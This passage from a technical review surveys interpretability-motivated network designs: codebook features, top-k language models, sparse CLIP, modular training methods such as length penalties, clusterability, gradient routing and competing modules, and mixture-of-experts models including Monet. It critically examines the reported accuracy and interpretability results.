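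Tamkin and colleagues add codebooks to a finished model, after the attention heads, the MLP layers or both, and then fine-tune it, meaning that they continue its training. They minimise

$$L_{\text{LM}} + \mathrm{MSE}\big(C(a),\, \mathrm{sg}(a)\big)$$

where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual language-modelling loss, $C(a)$ is the codebook's output, and MSE is the mean squared error. The second term keeps the codes from growing without limit. The operation $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) makes this term adjust the codes without changing the activations they replace. Since choosing codes is a yes-or-no decision, gradients go only to the codes that the network used. When Tamkin and colleagues trained just the codes to reconstruct the activations and left the network unchanged, it performed much worse. The network has to adapt to its codebooks.

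The accuracy lost depended on where the codebooks were and how many codes they could use:

| Fine-tuned model | Codebooks | Correct next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 21 million parameters, children's stories | None | 59.3% |
| | Attention, $k=8$ | 57.9% |
| | MLP, $k=100$ | 59.5% |
| 410 million parameters, Wikipedia | None | 50.5% |
| | Attention, $k=8$ | 46.7% |
| | Attention, $k=64$ | 48.4% |
| | MLP, $k=100$ | 42.5% |
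| 160 million parameters, Wikipedia | None | 46.8% |

With eight codes per attention head, the 410-million-parameter model was about as accurate as an ordinary model with 160 million. Tamkin and colleagues used the $k=8$ attention models for their interpretability experiments on language, so those models still had ordinary dense MLP layers. In their survey, Gao and colleagues call the method's behaviour at larger scales an open question.

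### Steering a model by switching codes

Tamkin and colleagues first tested the codes on a task whose features they knew. They generated number sequences from a machine with 100 states, each of which could lead to 10 others, and trained a small transformer with one active code per codebook. Some codes identified a particular state, and others identified a state together with the digit that followed. There were 686 possible combinations of state and digit, but each MLP layer had only 128 neurons. When active, the state codes were right 97.1% of the time, while the best matching neurons averaged 70.5%.

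Switching the codes in the MLP layers to those of another state made the model predict almost as if it were in that state. The codes therefore affect the output. But only 63.7% of the transitions this model generated were valid, compared with 96.8% without codebooks. Allowing 128 codes to be active at a time raised this to 95.8%, but left many more active codes to explain.

In the language models, they looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens of a passage and picked out those that seemed to follow a topic. They then switched on these codes at every token while the model wrote. In each codebook that contained topic codes, they either replaced one active code for each topic code, or replaced all eight with copies of a single topic code. For the Wikipedia model, the share of texts mentioning the topic was:

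| Topic | No change | One code replaced | All codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55% | 75% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90% |
| Songs | 20% | 32.5% | 85% |

A simple word-based program did the counting, so these figures show that the codes influence the topic, but they don't measure how well the model still writes. Even the smaller changes switched on 12 to 18 topic codes at once across the model, so they don't show that any single code controls the topic.

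Some codes were hard to label. One that seemed to represent fighting was active on "the" but not on the adjacent "quarrel". Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information at nearby tokens and uses attention to retrieve it later.

### Language models with top-k activations

Some later models have this kind of limit from the start of training. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, applied it to the residual stream, where only 64 of 1,024 or 2,048 channels could be nonzero. They introduced the limit gradually over the first fifth of training and left the last two layers dense. They say that it doesn't materially harm performance, but their own results for the largest pair of models suggest otherwise:

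| Test | Dense | Top-k |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on unseen training-type text (lower is better) | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 11.73 | 21.98 |
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 64.1% | 32.6% |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 37.5% | 27.9% |
| LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | 38.8% | 35.1% |
| WinoGrande, working out what a pronoun refers to | 53.2% | 52.3% |

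Guessing scores about 25% on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, so the top-k model lost most of its advantage over guessing on both. On WinoGrande, where guessing scores 50%, neither model did much better than guessing. A dense model of the same width with only 8 layers reached a perplexity of 11.22, better than that of the 24-layer top-k model.

The top-k neurons responded to a narrower range of tokens than the dense ones. This is weak evidence of meaningful features, since Heap and colleagues found that SAE features from random networks also often respond to only one or a few tokens. Strengthening a single neuron steered the model, but sometimes crudely. For example, strengthening a "number" neuron turned the opening of a story into a string of number words.

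The design makes it easier to study how features form, because a channel keeps its position across layers and throughout training. Takahashi and colleagues followed channel 894 as it came to respond to the word "work", first in the lower layers and later in nearly all layers. SAEs trained separately at each stage would have different features, which researchers would have to match up.

Korznikov and colleagues limited only the MLP neurons and left the residual stream dense. They trained 35 models on children's stories, with MLP layers between 1 and 64 times as wide as the residual stream, and allowed 8, 16, 32, 64 or any number of neurons to be active. If $M$ is the width multiple and $K$ the number of active neurons, the loss approximately followed

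$$L = 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

By this formula, reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide offsets the increase. Removing the limit altogether made a bigger difference, which is why the model with eight active neurons needed MLP layers eight times as wide as those of the dense model it matched. Very wide layers also had many neurons that were almost never active (22.9% at the greatest width with $K=8$), even though the researchers kept resetting inactive ones.

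Limiting only the MLP neurons probably partly explains why this model matched its dense counterpart while the top-k models of Takahashi and colleagues did not, though children's stories are also much easier to predict.

Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits behind individual predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. With only 11 MLP neurons left on, it kept 95% of that probability. Removing those 11 left about 20%, so the other neurons could still partly support the prediction. For 15 more prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons, and for one prompt 50 neurons were not enough to reach the 95% target. These circuits leave out the dense attention layers, and each explains one prediction, whereas OpenAI's circuits each cover a whole task.

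The team trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, to see how a narrower layer affects readable neurons. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined words for body parts, expressions of time and two other unrelated patterns. This is close to what the superposition hypothesis predicts, though a dense layer trained to copy a sparse one may not resemble a dense layer trained on text.

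### An image-text model

The sparse model that performs best relative to a matched dense model is a version of CLIP, a system originally from OpenAI for comparing images with text. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for a caption. Training gives matching pairs a high cosine similarity and other pairs a low one. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) expands the final vector from 768 entries to 55,296 and uses a ReLU to set negative entries to zero.

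These changes make the vectors sparse without a penalty or a fixed number of active units. If two vectors have no negative entries, their cosine similarity can be zero only if no unit is active in both. Training can therefore separate a photograph of a dog from a caption about a bridge by using different units for them. In small trials, an L1 penalty and a top-k limit both gave lower accuracy than the ReLU. Qin and colleagues think this is because the penalty and the limit cut activity sharply at the start of training, while the ReLU lets sparsity develop gradually.

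They trained two sparse versions of a large CLIP model and a dense one for comparison:

| Test | Dense | 0.66% of units active | 0.47% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| General classification, average of six datasets | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Fine-grained classification, average of six | 80.4% | 81.0% | 79.9% |
| Classifying marked objects | 53.3% | 55.5% | 56.0% |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
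| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

The sparse models were about as good at classification but worse at retrieval. Qin and colleagues suggest that these models concentrate on the main subject of an image, while captions often mention several. The expansion gave the image network 14% more parameters, which the researchers say could account for the gains.

The researchers measured a unit's readability by how similar the images that activate it are to one another, according to OpenAI's original CLIP. On ImageNet, the sparser model scored 0.559 and the better of two SAEs scored 0.521, compared with a baseline of 0.485 for the dataset. Those SAEs came from other CLIP models, so the difference may not be due to the training method alone. Most of the units responded to both images and words, which makes them easy to label. The researchers ran 98,619 words through the model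 and named each unit after the words that activated it most. Some units changed meaning during training, including one that changed from goatees to Ryan Gosling and then to David Beckham.

Qin and colleagues also used the units to control a language model's descriptions of images. After they connected the sparser image network to the language model, changing one or two units could make it describe a dog as a cat. Changing more units by large amounts often produced garbled answers. However, only the image network's final vector is sparse. Its units show what the network outputs for an image, but the layers that compute that output are as dense as before.

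### Sparsity for speed

Engineers also limit activations to save computation, and their tests usually don't examine what the active units mean. *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* (2025) describes a variant of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that keeps about 512 of the 24,576 neurons in each MLP layer. The test measured only how long the selection takes. A dense MLP block took 33 milliseconds, while a sparse block took 89 with an earlier selection method and 38 with the new one. The sparse block was still slower than the dense one because the program has to find the largest activations before it can skip the others.

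The new method saves time by aiming to find only 95% of the largest activations, so it may miss about 26 of the 512. This matters little for speed, but anyone interpreting the model would have to account for neurons that are inactive only because the search missed them. The human tests on vision models also showed that sparse activity doesn't make a neuron easy to understand. The Gemma variant may have interpretable neurons, but its latency isn't evidence for or against that.

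## Training a network to divide into modules

A module is a group of units with strong connections to one another and weak connections to the rest of the network. Sparse weights and activations leave less to trace, but they don't divide a network into modules that people can study separately. If 1,000 units can all influence one another, there are a million possible connections to consider. If the units form ten separate modules of 100, there are only 100,000, and someone studying one module can mostly ignore the other nine.

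### Structure and function

This definition concerns only where the weights are, so researchers call the property structural modularity. Functional modularity means that each part does something different, such as recognising animals. People need functional modularity to label the parts of a network, and structural modularity doesn't guarantee it. Suppose an engineer cuts an image classifier into two halves with no connections between them and adds up their outputs. Each half might learn a mediocre classifier for every class, so both would do the same thing even though the structure is perfectly modular.

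In experiments by Béna and Goodman (2025), cited in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026), structural modularity alone didn't make the parts of a network specialise. Whether the parts specialised seemed to depend on the architecture and on how limited the network's resources were. Mixture-of-experts models are built from separate subnetworks, but *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) found that each expert still handles many unrelated features.

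A unit's function can mean either what it responds to in the input or what it contributes to the output. Lange et al. grouped units both ways in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* and found little agreement between the resulting clusters. A network can therefore have clear modules by one standard but not the other.

Ordinary training produces some structural modularity. Filan and others (2021) measured it with spectral clustering, an algorithm that tries to divide a network by cutting only weak connections. Trained networks were typically easier to divide than untrained ones, and often easier than random networks with the same distribution of weights. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) applied interpretability tools to clusters found this way and reported some evidence that the clusters specialise.

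But a network can be more modular than a random one and still be far from separable. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) also use spectral clustering in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, and describe the clusters in trained models as "highly enmeshed". Researchers who want modules they can study separately probably have to train networks to form them.

### Charging connections by their length

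The order of neurons in an ordinary layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with their weights changes neither the network's outputs nor the usual penalties, so training does not favor placing related neurons near each other. In brains, position matters because a long connection uses more energy and space than a short one.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, copied this with a method called brain-inspired modular training. They gave each neuron a position and charged each weight for its length as well as its size. For neurons on a plane, the objective is essentially

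$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{j,k} d_{jk}\,|w_{jk}|, \qquad d_{jk} = |x_j - x_k| + y_*$$

Here $x_j$ and $x_k$ are the sideways positions of two neurons in neighbouring layers, and $y_*$ is the distance between the layers. If all connections had the same length, this would be an ordinary L1 penalty. In the experiments on formulas, the layers were 2 units wide and 0.1 apart. A connection straight to the next layer is therefore 0.1 long, and one that crosses the whole width is about 2.1 long, so its penalty is 21 times as large for a weight of the same size.

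Gradient descent can shrink the weight of a long connection but can't move the neurons closer together. Suppose a neuron at the left edge of one layer connects to a neuron at the right edge of the next, a neuron at the right edge connects to one at the left, and both weights are 1. The total penalty for these two connections is 4.2. If the two neurons in the first layer trade places, both connections become straight and the penalty falls to 0.2, with no effect on the outputs. This example ignores the neurons' incoming weights, which the method also counts. Every 200 training steps, the program tries such swaps for the neurons with the largest total weights and makes those that lower the penalty most.

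Liu and colleagues tested the method on small problems:

| Task | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated formulas | Loss 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Three formulas that share terms | Loss 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| A distance formula | Loss 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Adding numbers modulo 59 | Accuracy 100% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Accuracy 98.5% | 98.0% |

The paper calls the drop in performance modest at most. The loss rose about eightfold on the shared terms and elevenfold on the distance, though the errors on the formulas remained small. On the digits, the error rate rose from 1.5% to 2.0%, an increase of a third.

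The diagrams of the trained networks showed the structure of the formulas. When two outputs depended on different inputs, the network split into two parallel modules. For the formula $\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2+(x_3-x_4)^2}$, one layer had only one active neuron, whose activation closely tracked the sum under the square root. In the digit network, the swaps placed the outputs for 1 and 7 next to each other, probably because the digits look alike.

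The network for modular addition divided into three parallel modules, each with its own representation of the numbers, but it needed all three to add accurately. Removing one module reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, depending on the module. It seems likely that each module supplies evidence that the others lack. Liu and colleagues instead compare the modules to a majority vote, but in a simple majority vote, two voters who know the answer don't need the third. So although the modules are structurally separate, studying only one wouldn't explain how the network adds.

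The modules also depend on chance. When Liu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights, the connections after the second layer were quite different, although the modules mostly stayed in the same places. Different random starting points produced various arrangements, usually with an odd number of modules. A description of one trained network may therefore not apply to another trained on the same task.

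Liu and colleagues judged readability mainly by looking at the diagrams, which draw each weight as a line whose thickness shows its size. They admit that the networks look sparse partly because the thinnest lines are invisible. When they deleted the smallest weights on one toy problem, networks trained with the length penalty gave a better trade-off between size and loss than networks trained with L1 alone. This suggests the thin lines matter less than in an L1 network. Every experiment ran on a laptop processor in two hours or less, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the method works on larger problems. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the method to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to act from rewards, and adds ways to find the modules automatically instead of by eye.

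### Rewarding weights inside preset blocks

Golechha's two studies decide in advance which units belong together. The engineer divides each layer into blocks, and training rewards the network for keeping its weights inside them. The measure, called clusterability, is the share of squared weight that connects units in the same block:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same block}} w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}^2}$$

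Take two layers of four units, each divided into two blocks of two:

$$W = \left(\begin{array}{cc|cc} 3 & 1 & 1 & 0\\ 1 & 2 & 0 & 1\\ \hline 0 & 1 & 2 & 1\\ 1 & 0 & 1 & 3\end{array}\right)$$

The squared weights add up to 15 in each of the two blocks and to 4 outside them, so $C = 30/34 \approx 0.88$. Random weights would give about 0.5 with two blocks and 0.25 with four. Training can increase $C$ by minimising a loss such as $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda(1-C)$.

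Because $C$ uses squared weights, small weights outside the blocks barely lower it. If all eight of those weights were 0.2, their squares would add up to only 0.32 and $C$ would be 0.99, even though the eight would make up about 10% of the total weight by absolute size. Small weights can still matter, so a score near 1 doesn't prove that the modules are independent.

Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, used an earlier version called "enmeshment loss". They report that the clusters learned "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. In the 2025 study, the circuits were again smaller, but the clusters were no more specialised by task than those of ordinary models.

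The later result is the clearest example in this research of a network dividing into modules without distinct functions. This is easy to explain because the loss rewards separation regardless of what the modules do. With few connections between blocks, a computation that starts in one block has to stay there, which could make circuits smaller even if every block handles a bit of every class. Smaller circuits still help someone trace a single behaviour, but they don't make it possible to label each module by its function.

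Rossigneux and Haroun trained networks with the clusterability loss to compare with their own method. Their results give little support to their claim that the loss damages accuracy. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy was 57.7% with the loss and 58.8% without it. On CIFAR-100, it was 49.0% with the loss and 47.8% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

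### Assigning a capability to a region

If structure alone doesn't determine what a module does, an engineer can assign the jobs directly. Gradient routing, which Cloud and others introduced in 2024, does this by controlling which parameters learn from which data. As Rossigneux and Haroun describe it, the engineer supplies gradient masks that depend on the training example. In symbols, an update looks like

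$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\; m(x) \odot \nabla_\theta L(x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The mask $m(x)$ is 1 for the parameters that may learn from example $x$ and 0 for the others.

Suppose a network has two regions, A and B, and the engineer wants it to store everything it learns about viruses in A. On a passage about viruses, the mask is 1 for A and 0 for B, so only A changes, even if the unmasked gradient would have changed both. On other text, the mask might be 0 for A and 1 for B.

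The natural test is to ablate region A after training. If the region holds the knowledge about viruses, the loss should rise sharply on text about viruses and hardly change on other text. Any increase on other text is one drawback of putting the capability in one place.

Gradient routing gives a region a known purpose from the start, which neither length penalties nor clusterability can do. But it requires someone to decide beforehand which capability matters and to recognise the data that teaches it. If that person overlooks some passages about viruses, region B will learn from them. Masking the gradients also leaves both regions active while the network computes its output, so B can learn to use whatever A provides. Removing A would then harm abilities that were supposed to be in B.

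### Modules that compete for inputs

Rossigneux and Haroun let the modules find their own jobs by competing. They divide a layer of 512 units into modules, usually four. For each image, the program measures how strongly every module responds, keeps the one with the strongest response and sets the others to zero. It also converts the responses into probabilities $q_k$ with a softmax and adds a term to the loss:

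$$L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\Big[\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(q(x_i))}_{\text{uncertainty per image}} - \underbrace{H(\bar q)}_{\text{variety overall}}\Big], \qquad H(q) = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$$

$B$ is the number of images in a training batch and $\bar q$ is the average of their probabilities. The entropy $H$ is zero when one module has all the probability and highest when all modules have equal probability.

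With two images and two modules, the term is $0.69 - 0.69 = 0$ if both images are split evenly between the modules, and $0 - 0 = 0$ if both go entirely to the same module. If each image goes entirely to a different module, it is $0 - 0.69 = -0.69$. Training therefore favours confident choices that use all the modules. Without the second part, a module that happened to respond slightly more at the start could receive more images, learn more from them and eventually receive them all.

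The image labels affect only the ordinary classification loss. To find out whether the modules specialised anyway, Rossigneux and Haroun measured the mutual information between an image's class and its strongest module. The mutual information is 0 if knowing the class doesn't help predict the module, and $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ if four equally used modules each have their own classes.

| Training on ImageNet-100 | Accuracy | Mutual information |
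|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.04 |
| Clusterability loss | 57.7% | 0.05 |
| Competition | 57.8% | 0.65 |

Classes from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. Results were similar for ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer. With 16 modules, the mutual information rose to 1.30 (out of a possible 2.77) and accuracy fell to 56.8%.

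The mutual information score overstates the benefit of competition. The added term rewards modules for dividing up the images, so the score measures something close to what training targeted, even though the labels played no part in the routing. The ordinary network also has no real modules to measure, since Rossigneux and Haroun cut its layer into blocks at arbitrary places.

Ablation is a better test because it shows whether a module matters more for its own classes. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that it used most, removed one module at a time and compared the damage:

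| Layer | Training | Drop on the module's own classes | Drop on other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Ordinary | 32.2 points | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Second | Clusterability loss | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Second | Competition | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Third | Ordinary | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Third | Clusterability loss | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Third | Competition | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |

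In the second layer, competition did barely better than arbitrary blocks in an ordinary network. The third layer gives much stronger evidence of specialisation. Competition also divided the classes more evenly, with 23 to 28 per module, while the clusterability loss left one module in the third layer with 86 of the 100 classes. These figures come from one training run per method, so small differences don't mean much.

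Rossigneux and Haroun also checked whether the modules reflect stable categories, by training separate networks with four and eight modules. Of the pairs of classes that shared a module when there were four, 28% still shared one when there were eight. The expected figure is 14% by chance, and about 48% if four equal groups were each split in half. The eight modules therefore partly subdivide the four, but many of the boundaries between groups are different.

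Rossigneux and Haroun's most useful finding comes from a control experiment in which all the modules stayed on during training, while the added term still encouraged them to compete. These modules also specialised in particular classes. But when Rossigneux and Haroun kept only the strongest module on during testing, accuracy fell because the modules had learned to rely on one another. In sparse training, the selected module has to support the right answer without the others, and only that module learns from the classification loss. A module can therefore have a clear label and still depend on the others, so examining it alone would miss part of the computation.

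Modules trained to work alone can interfere with one another when they are all on. Switching every module on reduced accuracy from 58.1% to 53.5% in a network with one divided layer, and from 59.4% to 36.2% in a network with two.

Even the sparsely trained modules work independently only within their own layer, because they all depend on the same image-processing layers before them and the same dense classifier after them. Rossigneux and Haroun divided at most three layers and don't claim to have found complete circuits. Dividing the earliest of the three fully connected layers reduced accuracy the most. They attribute this to its features still being too general to assign to one module.

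### Penalising routes instead of weights

Most of these methods act on one layer or one connection at a time, but information usually passes through several connections before it affects the output. This matters most in recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed their hidden activations back into themselves. Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026) show in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* that such a network can keep its inputs separate without visible modules.

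Sharma and colleagues gave small recurrent networks 16 noisy inputs in four groups of four and trained them to output each group's average. With 16 hidden units, a network could have kept the groups in separate blocks, but the hidden weights had a correlation of only 0.24 with the ideal pattern of connections. When the researchers added up all the routes from each input to each output, the groups became clear, with a correlation of 0.99.

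The calculation uses powers of the weight matrix. If $W$ contains all the connections in the network, an entry of $W^2$ adds up the two-step routes between two units, multiplying the weights along each route. $W^3$ does the same for three-step routes. Sharma and colleagues used this to replace the L1 penalty with one on routes from inputs to outputs:

$$L_{\text{task}} + \beta \sum_{i,o} |R_{io}|, \qquad R = \sum_{k=1}^{10} (\alpha W)^k$$

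With $\alpha = 0.8$, longer routes count for less. The penalty can differ greatly from L1. Suppose an input connects to two hidden units with weights of 1, and those units connect to the same output with weights of 1 and −1. The L1 penalty for these four connections is 4. The new penalty is 0, because the two routes contribute $1 \times 1 + 1 \times (-1) = 0$.

On both tasks Sharma and colleagues tried, the best networks trained with the route penalty had a lower test error than the best trained with L1. Strong penalties also harmed their accuracy less, while the error of the L1 networks rose quickly. The researchers conclude that sparsity should apply to routes instead of individual weights.

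The cancellation in the example is a drawback for interpretability. Under the penalty, the output counts as independent of the input, but someone tracing the network would still find four connections and have to work out that they cancel. If the hidden units are nonlinear, the routes may cancel for some inputs and not for others. The networks trained this way had larger weights than the L1 networks, so at least part of the reduction may come from balancing routes against each other instead of removing them.

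Sharma and colleagues didn't test whether people find the resulting networks easier to understand. Their tasks also had modules built in, so they knew which pattern to look for. Applying the idea to a transformer would first require deciding what counts as a node and a connection, since attention routes information between tokens differently for each input.

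## Mixtures of experts designed to be read

Many large language models already contain separate subnetworks. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single MLP of an ordinary transformer layer with many MLPs, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. If every expert had one clear function, a person could learn a lot about how the model processed a token from the list of experts that ran.

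### How the layer works

For a token with vector $x$, the layer works as follows:

1. A small matrix $W_r$, the router, gives each expert a score, $r = W_r x$.
2. The $k$ experts with the highest scores run, and the rest don't.
3. A softmax turns the scores of those $k$ experts into weights that add up to 1.
4. The layer adds up the experts' outputs, each multiplied by its weight.

If $T$ is the set of selected experts and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, the layer computes

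$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{r_j}}$$

With four experts, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k=2$, the first two experts run with weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

Engineers use this design for efficiency. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, has 128 experts in each of these layers and runs 8 per token, so each token uses a sixteenth of the expert weights. The model can store much more than a dense model that does the same amount of computation, but all the experts still have to fit in memory.

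### Why balanced experts may lose their subjects

A router left to itself tends to send everything to a few experts, and the others learn little. Engineers therefore usually add a load-balancing loss. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, give the standard version for $N$ experts:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \alpha N \sum_{e=1}^{N} f_e P_e$$

Here $f_e$ is the share of a training batch that goes to expert $e$, $P_e$ is the average probability the router gives that expert, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the loss.

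Suppose four experts specialise in code, medicine, history and law, and a batch is half code and half medicine. The code and medicine experts each process half the tokens, so the sum multiplied by $N$ is $4(0.5^2 + 0.5^2) = 2$. If the router spread the same batch evenly over all four experts, the result would be $4 \times 4 \times 0.25^2 = 1$. The loss is therefore lower when the router sends some of the code and medicine to the history and law experts. Lasy and colleagues make this argument for small batches, which may cover few subjects. The argument is weaker for OLMoE, one of the two models they studied, because its batches of 4 million tokens probably cover many subjects.

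Their other argument applies even without a balancing loss. Two subjects that seldom occur together can share an expert with little interference, just as rare features can share a neuron. The router may therefore do better by assigning an expert several unrelated subjects than several similar ones.

### What ordinary experts do

To test this, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find, for each expert, the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They had a language model describe the features and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with only one subject should have had all 20 features in one cluster. On average, an expert's features fell into 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. Random assignment would give about 16.6, so the experts had some coherence but not much. One expert responded to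 both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

Longer descriptions that listed an expert's separate triggers predicted routing fairly well. Lasy and colleagues scored them with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes missed cases and false alarms. The descriptions averaged 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, compared with 0.26 for always predicting that the expert would run.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, reached a more favourable conclusion by looking at what experts write instead of what activates them. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of three mixture layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because a layer's output is a weighted sum, the activation of an active autoencoder feature $i$ splits exactly into one contribution per selected expert, plus a constant:

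$$f_i = \sum_{j \in T} g_j\,(w_i \cdot u_j) + b_i$$

In this formula, $u_j$ is the output of expert $j$ and $w_i$ is the direction the autoencoder reads for the feature. Zhuo and colleagues called an expert dominant for a feature if its average share of the positive contributions was at least 20%. Depending on the layer, 85% to 93% of features had just one or two dominant experts.

This shows that few experts produce each feature, but not that each expert produces few kinds of feature. In layer 30, the average expert dominated about 9,170 of them. Zhuo and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.5 describe up to 2,000 features per expert and judge how many fitted a theme:

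| Theme of the expert | Its features that fit | Features of other experts that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

They give these figures for only four of the layer's 128 experts, and another expert combined algorithms with exercise and health. Still, an expert with 87% of its features about Java is clearly specialised, so Lasy and colleagues' result doesn't hold for every expert. The difference may come from the models, since gpt-oss-20b has only 32 experts per layer and OLMoE 64. It may also come from the method, because an expert could be active on many kinds of text while its output features are mostly about one.

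The neurons inside an expert may be easier to read than the expert as a whole. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that a single neuron in an expert often detects a concept almost as well as a larger group of neurons does, whereas single neurons in dense models do much worse.

### Mixtures in a toy model

Chaudhari and colleagues looked for a cause by adapting the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. They compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. The dense network could use all 20 dimensions for every input, while the mixtures divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Each expert has its own dimensions, so features in different experts can't interfere with one another.

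The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and the number fell towards one as the number of experts grew. Dividing the dimensions also raised the loss by about 0.03 to 0.08 compared with the dense network, but this gap shrank with more experts. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that mixtures might be more interpretable without performing worse.

The trend with the number of experts is uncertain because of how they measured it:

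$$\text{features per dimension} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_e p_e\,\frac{\|W^e\|_F^2}{m}$$

$W^e$ contains the feature directions of expert $e$, which has $m$ dimensions. Chaudhari and colleagues describe $p_e$ both as the probability that an expert is used and as its average router weight. The probabilities add up to $k$, so the formula divides by $k$, but the weights already add up to 1. If $p_e$ is the weight, this division alone makes the score five times lower for the mixture with 20 experts, which ran five at a time, but doesn't change it for the mixture with 4, which ran one at a time. "Monosemantic" here means that features don't overlap, and a neuron could still respond to several of them.

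### Monet's quarter of a million experts

If experts are hard to interpret because each has to cover too many subjects, adding more experts may help. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) reports that experts in vision models became steadily more specific to single classes as their number rose from 32 to 1,024. But having more experts doesn't make every expert clear. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) manually inspected the words that 8,192 experts promote and found that about 15% of the experts had a single obvious category.

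The obstacle is memory. Even if each expert had only one hidden neuron, a million of them would take 4.3 billion parameters per layer in a model with 2,048 residual channels. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, avoid this by building experts from shared parts. In the simpler of their two designs, a layer stores 512 first halves, which read from the residual stream, and 512 second halves, which write to it. Any first half can combine with any second half, which gives $512 \times 512 = 262{,}144$ experts for the storage cost of 512:

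$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\varphi(U_i x + b_i) + c_j$$

$U_i$ and $b_i$ belong to first half $i$, and $V_j$ and $c_j$ belong to second half $j$. The router scores the two sets of halves separately and multiplies the results, so a first half with a routing weight of 0.6 and a second half with 0.5 form an expert with a routing weight of 0.3. In the other design, each expert gets half of its weights from a left part and half from a right part.

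The program never has to build the experts one by one, because it can rearrange the sum:

$$\sum_{i,j} g_i\,h_j\,V_j\,\varphi(U_i x + b_i) = \sum_j h_j V_j \Big(\sum_i g_i\,\varphi(U_i x + b_i)\Big)$$

Monet computes all the parts and gives the ones that weren't selected a weight of zero, so it loses much of the reduction in computation that makes ordinary mixtures of experts attractive.

The experts also depend on one another. If the router selects two first halves and two second halves, all four combinations run, including any that are irrelevant to the token. The 262,144 experts are combinations of only 1,024 learned parts, so the layer can learn fewer separate jobs than the number of experts suggests.

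Training adds two terms to the language-modelling loss. One keeps use of the parts even. The other, the ambiguity loss, is one minus the largest router weight, averaged over the two sets. It falls as the router puts more weight on a single part, whether or not the tokens sent to an expert have anything in common.

### Inspecting and removing Monet's experts

Park and colleagues inspected each expert by listing the tokens for which it received the highest router weights. One expert responded to names of US states and another to chemical formulas. Two experts responded to "Bay", one in "Bay Area" and the other in "Bayesian", which suggests that they used the context and not just the token. These are selected examples of strong responses, so they don't show how many experts are this clear or what the experts do at lower weights.

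The removal experiments are stronger evidence. Park and colleagues assigned an expert to a domain if its routing probability there was at least twice as high as in any other domain. They then deleted the experts for one domain at a time and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Deleting a domain's experts lowered accuracy in that domain by 5.5 points for chemistry and 4.7 for biology, but only 1.2 for physics and 0.8 for law. No deletion lowered accuracy in any other domain by more than 2.4 points.

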